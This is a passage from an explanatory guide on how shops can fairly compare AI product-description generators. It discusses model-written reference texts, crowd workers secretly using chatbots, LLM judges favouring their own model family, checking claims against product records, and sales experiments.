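The easiest option is to keep the existing references and report scores separately by date and likely origin. A generator that writes better should lead on every group of references, while one that only shares its model family's phrasing should lead mostly on references from that family.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the necessary record of whether a person or a model wrote each reference answer in *RPC-Bench*, which tests how well models understand research papers. The answers are based on authors' replies to peer reviewers. A DeepSeek model and a GLM model each turned the replies into questions and answers, and annotators picked the better version or wrote their own. Annotators wrote 65.5% of the answers in the validation and test sets, the DeepSeek model 22.5% and the GLM model 12.0%. The researchers then tested newer models from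 both families.

Their results illustrate why it helps to split the scores as well. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored higher than GPT-5 on ROUGE-L (19.2 to 16.9), although LLM judges rated GPT-5's answers as more correct and complete (68.2 to 56.9). DeepSeek-V3.2 may have gained from phrasing its answers like the older DeepSeek model that wrote some of the references. But its answers were also shorter than GPT-5's, and closer in length to the references. An overall average can't separate these explanations, because similar phrasing would give DeepSeek-V3.2 a lead mainly on the DeepSeek-written references, whereas length would help it on all of them.

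Using several references per product can also help, depending on how the metric combines them. In the bottle example above, generator B scored 0.82 against its own old text and 0.38 against a person's, while generator A scored 0.45 and 0.67. If only the best match counts, B wins by 0.82 to 0.67, and adding more human references may never change that. Averaging the two scores still leaves B ahead, by 0.60 to 0.56. With a second human reference that gave the same scores as the first, A would win by 0.60 to 0.53. Dropping every reference that came from a tested model's family is simpler, if the shop knows which ones those are.

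### A protocol for comparing two generators

Suppose a shop is thinking of replacing its listing tool, B, with a new generator, A. It has descriptions of 600 products and has kept the tool's logs. It could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the settings and instructions of both generators, and give both the same product records without the existing descriptions.
2. Before scoring anything, label each reference with its likely origin and the earliest date on which an archive holds the same wording.
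3. Calculate A's lead over B on each reference, and average the leads within each group.
4. Drop every reference that a relative of either generator wrote or drafted, and report the overall lead with and without them.
5. Commission new references for some of the dropped products, and check whether the lead changes.
6. Choose A only if it leads on the remaining references and also does well in a test without references.

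The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| References | Number | A's average lead, in ROUGE-L points |
|---|---|---|
| Archived before November 2022 | 200 | +1.6 |
| Newer, origin unknown | 250 | +0.3 |
| Newer, drafted by B or a relative | 150 | −6.0 |
| All | 600 | −0.8 |
| All except B's drafts | 450 | +0.9 |

B wins on the full set, but A wins once the shop drops B's drafts. The shop can also use A's lead on the middle group to estimate how many of those unknown references came from B's family. If the three groups are otherwise alike and a share s of the unknown references came from B's family, that lead should be 1.6 − 7.6s. A lead of 0.3 implies that s is about 17%, or 43 of the 250.

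The shop still shouldn't conclude that A is better. If A's lead varies between products with a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% interval for the lead of 0.9 runs from about −0.2 to 2.0. The difference between the archived references and B's drafts is much clearer, at 7.6 points with an interval of about 5 to 10. So the shop knows that using B's drafts as references favours B, but not which generator writes better. It would need about 440 independent references to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 1.6 points.

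Step 5 is needed because old and new listings often cover different products. Generator A might do better on the archived group because it is good at describing kettles, or because it memorised those pages in training. Scoring both generators against two references for the same product, as the researchers did in the Czech case, rules out skill with kettles as the explanation, and using newly written references rules out memorisation.

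The protocol deals with dependence but doesn't remove the ceiling that appears when both generators write better than the sellers.

### Commission new human text

A shop can pay for new references, but the writers may use a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested for this on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They offered a dollar for summarizing a medical abstract in about 100 words, and 44 workers sent in 46 different summaries. The task is laborious for a person and easy for a model, as is describing a product from its record.

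A general detector identified only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own on 128 summaries that workers had written for a 2019 study and 320 by ChatGPT. It flagged 21 of the 46 summaries being tested as model-written at a probability threshold of 50%, and 15 at a threshold of 98%. From these two counts, the researchers estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers used a language model. Because the sample was so small, the 95% intervals together span 20% to 61%.

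The researchers had also logged keystrokes, which the detector didn't use. The detector classed all five summaries that workers typed without pasting as human. Among summaries that involved pasting, 13 shared little wording with the abstract, and the detector flagged 10 of those. These workers had evidently pasted something other than the abstract, most likely a chatbot's answer.

In a follow-up study, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) tried to stop workers from using language models. They moved the task to Prolific, a similar site aimed at researchers, and divided 720 workers among nine conditions. Some workers had to work from an image of the abstract or couldn't paste text. The researchers asked some directly not to use a language model, and asked others indirectly, by telling them to write "in your own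 words". The table gives the estimated share of model-written summaries.

| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with an obstacle cut the estimate almost in half, from around 30%. An indirect request without an obstacle had no effect. Asking workers afterwards isn't a reliable substitute. The researchers caught 31 workers by strict signs, such as finishing impossibly fast or pasting in parts of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it.

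The direct request also had a drawback. The researchers counted how many keywords carrying essential information each summary kept. Among summaries that the detector classed as human, the request lowered this measure by 6.2%. Part of the drop may be an artefact, because model-written summaries kept more keywords and the request probably meant that fewer of them were misclassed as human. But people may also leave out more when they work unaided. A shop could reduce the problem by giving its writers a list of the facts to include.

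Even with the best countermeasures, chatbots would write about 80 of 500 commissioned references. Workers use different chatbots, but the most popular one will have written the most references, so a shop should be especially careful when testing a model from the company that makes that chatbot.

These percentages date from July 2023 and should not be taken as current rates. Chatbots now read images easily, so showing the product record as a picture is a weaker obstacle than it was. No comparable experiment on product descriptions appears to exist.

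Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, asked 155 researchers about their experience between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using models. This figure doesn't measure how many texts were affected, and researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond. Some researchers may also have missed it, since the most experienced reported it more often (60%).

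Of the 44, 41 had expected model use, and 31 of those had taken precautions, most often warnings and attention checks. They recognised model use mainly by an AI-like style or a very short completion time, and only five used a detector. Just over half removed the suspect answers, while 14% kept them without special treatment. Velutharambath and colleagues advise researchers to report how they filtered answers and to compare results before and after filtering, as in step 4 of the protocol.

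Some respondents preferred a small in-house group whose work they could check. For a shop, this might mean ten writers at supervised computers, each describing 50 products. This costs more per text, but the shop knows who wrote its references.

### When people choose instead of write

Shops also pay people to choose between two descriptions. A worker who lets a chatbot choose leaves no text for a detector to examine. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) developed a way to score workers without knowing the right answers. Their score measures how much a worker agrees with other workers beyond what could be predicted from a model's answers.

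The shop first has a model make the same choices. It then takes the products on which the model gave the same answer, and calculates

score = agreement with another worker on the same product − agreement across different products

Suppose the model picks A's description for 100 products. Two honest workers each pick A's for 70 of them, and they make the same choice on 70% of the products. One worker's choice on one product matches the other's choice on a different product 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, so each worker scores 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.12. A worker who copies the model always picks A's, and so agrees with an honest worker 70% of the time whether their choices are for the same product or different ones. The copying worker therefore scores zero.

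Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. On average, the method had an 85% chance of scoring a randomly chosen real worker above a cheater, compared with 70% for the best of four older methods. On three datasets of offensive comments, its advantage was only one or two percentage points.

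The method works best when the shop uses the same model the workers copied, which the shop can only guess. It also gives low scores to some honest workers, such as people with unusual tastes, so it is better for judging a whole dataset than for refusing to pay someone. The researchers offer only a rough extension to written answers. A shop could use the method on preference judgements, but it wouldn't show whether a worker had written a description unaided.

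### Score without references

If a test has no references, nobody needs to know who wrote them. EcomWriteBench, JD.com's benchmark of retail writing tasks, works this way. Its three LLM judges score each response from 0 to 10 on whichever of 37 abilities apply to the task, such as keeping to a length limit or giving specific information instead of filler. The overall score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

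Here each a is the judges' average score for one ability, each w is that ability's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Liang and colleagues learned the weights from retail practitioners' choices between pairs of responses. They fitted the weights to put each preferred response ahead by a set margin, with a penalty for shortfalls. They fitted general weights first, then adapted them to each category and task.

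The method raised agreement with the practitioners to 89%, from 79% for a single overall score. Scoring the abilities separately but weighting them equally gave 82.5%, so most of the gain came from the learned weights.

Two features of the comparison make the method look better. A tie counts as wrong, and the average of three whole-number scores will tie much more often than a weighted sum of many scores, so some of the ten-point gap may come from ties. The main results also use only the 18,780 pairs on which the practitioners were unanimous. On a wider set of 39,321 pairs where a majority preferred one response, agreement was 77.31% for the learned weights and 69.22% for the single score. Since the wider set includes the unanimous pairs, agreement on the remaining 20,541 must have been about 67% and 61%, respectively. When two good generators are close in quality, many of the pairs will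 be this harder kind to judge.

The three judges are also models, and all are among the 15 configurations the benchmark ranks. One of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came second with 9.577, behind GPT-5.6 Sol's 9.581, while the fourth-placed model had 9.535. If Gemini rated its own responses 0.13 points too high, that would explain its lead over fourth place, because its rating counts for a third of the average. The same four models led whichever judge Liang and colleagues used, so the leading group seems reliable, but the order within it doesn't. A shop comparing generators should not use judges from the same model families.

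Weights learned from preferences can also undervalue accuracy, because a practitioner who overlooks a false claim may prefer the text that contains it. Suppose a lively description of the bottle gets 10 for everything except factual support, where it gets 2 because it has "hot" where it should have "cold". A dull, correct description gets 10 for factual support and 7 for everything else. The false description scores higher overall if factual support carries less than 3/11, or about 27%, of the weight. A shop can avoid this by rejecting inaccurate descriptions before applying the weighted score.

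A shop wouldn't need thousands of judgements to set its own weights. Agreement was already 85.4% with about 21 pairs per task and weights partly shared between tasks. But the pairs came from many tasks, and a shop that only tests descriptions would have fewer tasks to share weights between.

### Check claims against the product record

In the bottle example, a checker can compare each description directly with the manufacturer's record, which lists five facts: the bottle is steel, is insulated, holds 750 ml, and keeps drinks cold for 24 hours and hot for 12. The checker splits the description into separate claims and looks for each one in the record.

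| | "steel bottle 750 ml keeps drinks hot 24 hours" | "insulated flask three quarters of a litre chills drinks for a day" |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the record supports | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Facts in the record that the text includes | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| BLEU against the seller's page | 0.66 | 0 |

The true description does better on both counts, whereas BLEU scored the false one much higher. The second count matters because without it a generator could get a perfect result by writing only "steel bottle". A simple program can compare numbers and units, but matching "three quarters of a litre" to "750 ml" may take a language model or a person.

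It is best to count claims that contradict the record separately from claims the record doesn't mention. "Keeps drinks hot 24 hours" contradicts the record, so it is an error. "Bamboo lid" isn't in the record but may be true, and the shop has to look at the product to find out. Phrases like "perfect for any occasion" don't correspond to any field in the record. The check also can't assess whether the text is pleasant to read.

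The method replaces the question of who wrote the description with the question of who wrote the record. If a careless seller made errors in the record, a generator that repeats them gets full marks. If a model filled in the record, the check can become circular. When eBay's tool mistook a mousepad for a plaque, comparing the tool's title with the item details it had generated would have shown no contradiction, and a generator that correctly wrote "mousepad" would have failed.

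A shop should therefore record who or what filled in each field, and report results separately for data from manufacturers, sellers and models. It should also compare a sample of records with the physical products. If it checks 100 randomly chosen fields and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 3%. That is accurate enough to tell a generator with 10% false claims from one with 2%, but not to compare two generators that both have about 1%.

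### Measure what buyers do

A shop can compare two generators without references or judges by showing each one's descriptions to a random half of its visitors and comparing sales. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* reports seven experiments of this general kind at a large international retailer in 2023 and 2024, each testing a different use of generative AI. In the five with detailed sales data, the results ranged from no detectable effect to a 16.3% rise in sales.

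The 16.3% figure came from an experiment on a chatbot that answered questions before a purchase, not on product descriptions. Customers in the comparison group got only an automatic message that no help was available. The experiment on descriptions covered about 45,000 products and 4.8 million shoppers, and sales rose by 2.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.4% to 3.8%.

The retailer also kept the original text, so the 2.1% doesn't measure how a model's description compares with a person's. Nearly half of the retailer's own products originally had little or no text. Among English-language descriptions, sales rose by 6.5% where the original had fewer than 50 words and didn't change significantly where it had more. The gain may have come simply from giving shoppers some text to read.

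In another of the experiments, which did replace human text, the retailer had a model rewrite sellers' titles for advertisements on Google and randomly assigned 1.2 million products to the old or new titles. Sales were 4.5% lower with the new titles, a difference that chance could explain, and the advertisements got fewer views and clicks. The researchers suspect that the model, which had no special training for advertising, dropped keywords that matter in advertisements. Google's system also decides which advertisements people see, so the result doesn't reflect shoppers' preferences alone.

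Few shops could run such a test on two good generators. Most visitors buy nothing and a few spend a lot, so average spending is very noisy. If spending varied as much as it did in the description experiment, a shop would need about 12 million visitors per generator for an 80% chance of detecting a 1% difference in sales. Counting how many visitors buy anything is less noisy, but would still take more than 3 million visitors per generator.

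Sales also don't measure accuracy, because a false claim can sell a product. Suppose that out of every 1,000 visitors, 40 buy the bottle when the description is correct, and 5% of those buyers return it. If the description falsely promises hot drinks for 24 hours, 44 buy it and 8% of them return it. Even after returns, the false description sells more bottles, about 40 compared with 38. Some buyers never test the claim, and others don't think a cheap bottle is worth sending back.

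In the retailer's experiment, the return rate fell by 3.9% with the generated descriptions, and customers' ratings didn't change significantly. This is some evidence that the added text wasn't misleading large numbers of people. But the researchers couldn't separate the effects of better information and more persuasive writing, and they caution that returns may understate dissatisfaction when sending a product back is costly.
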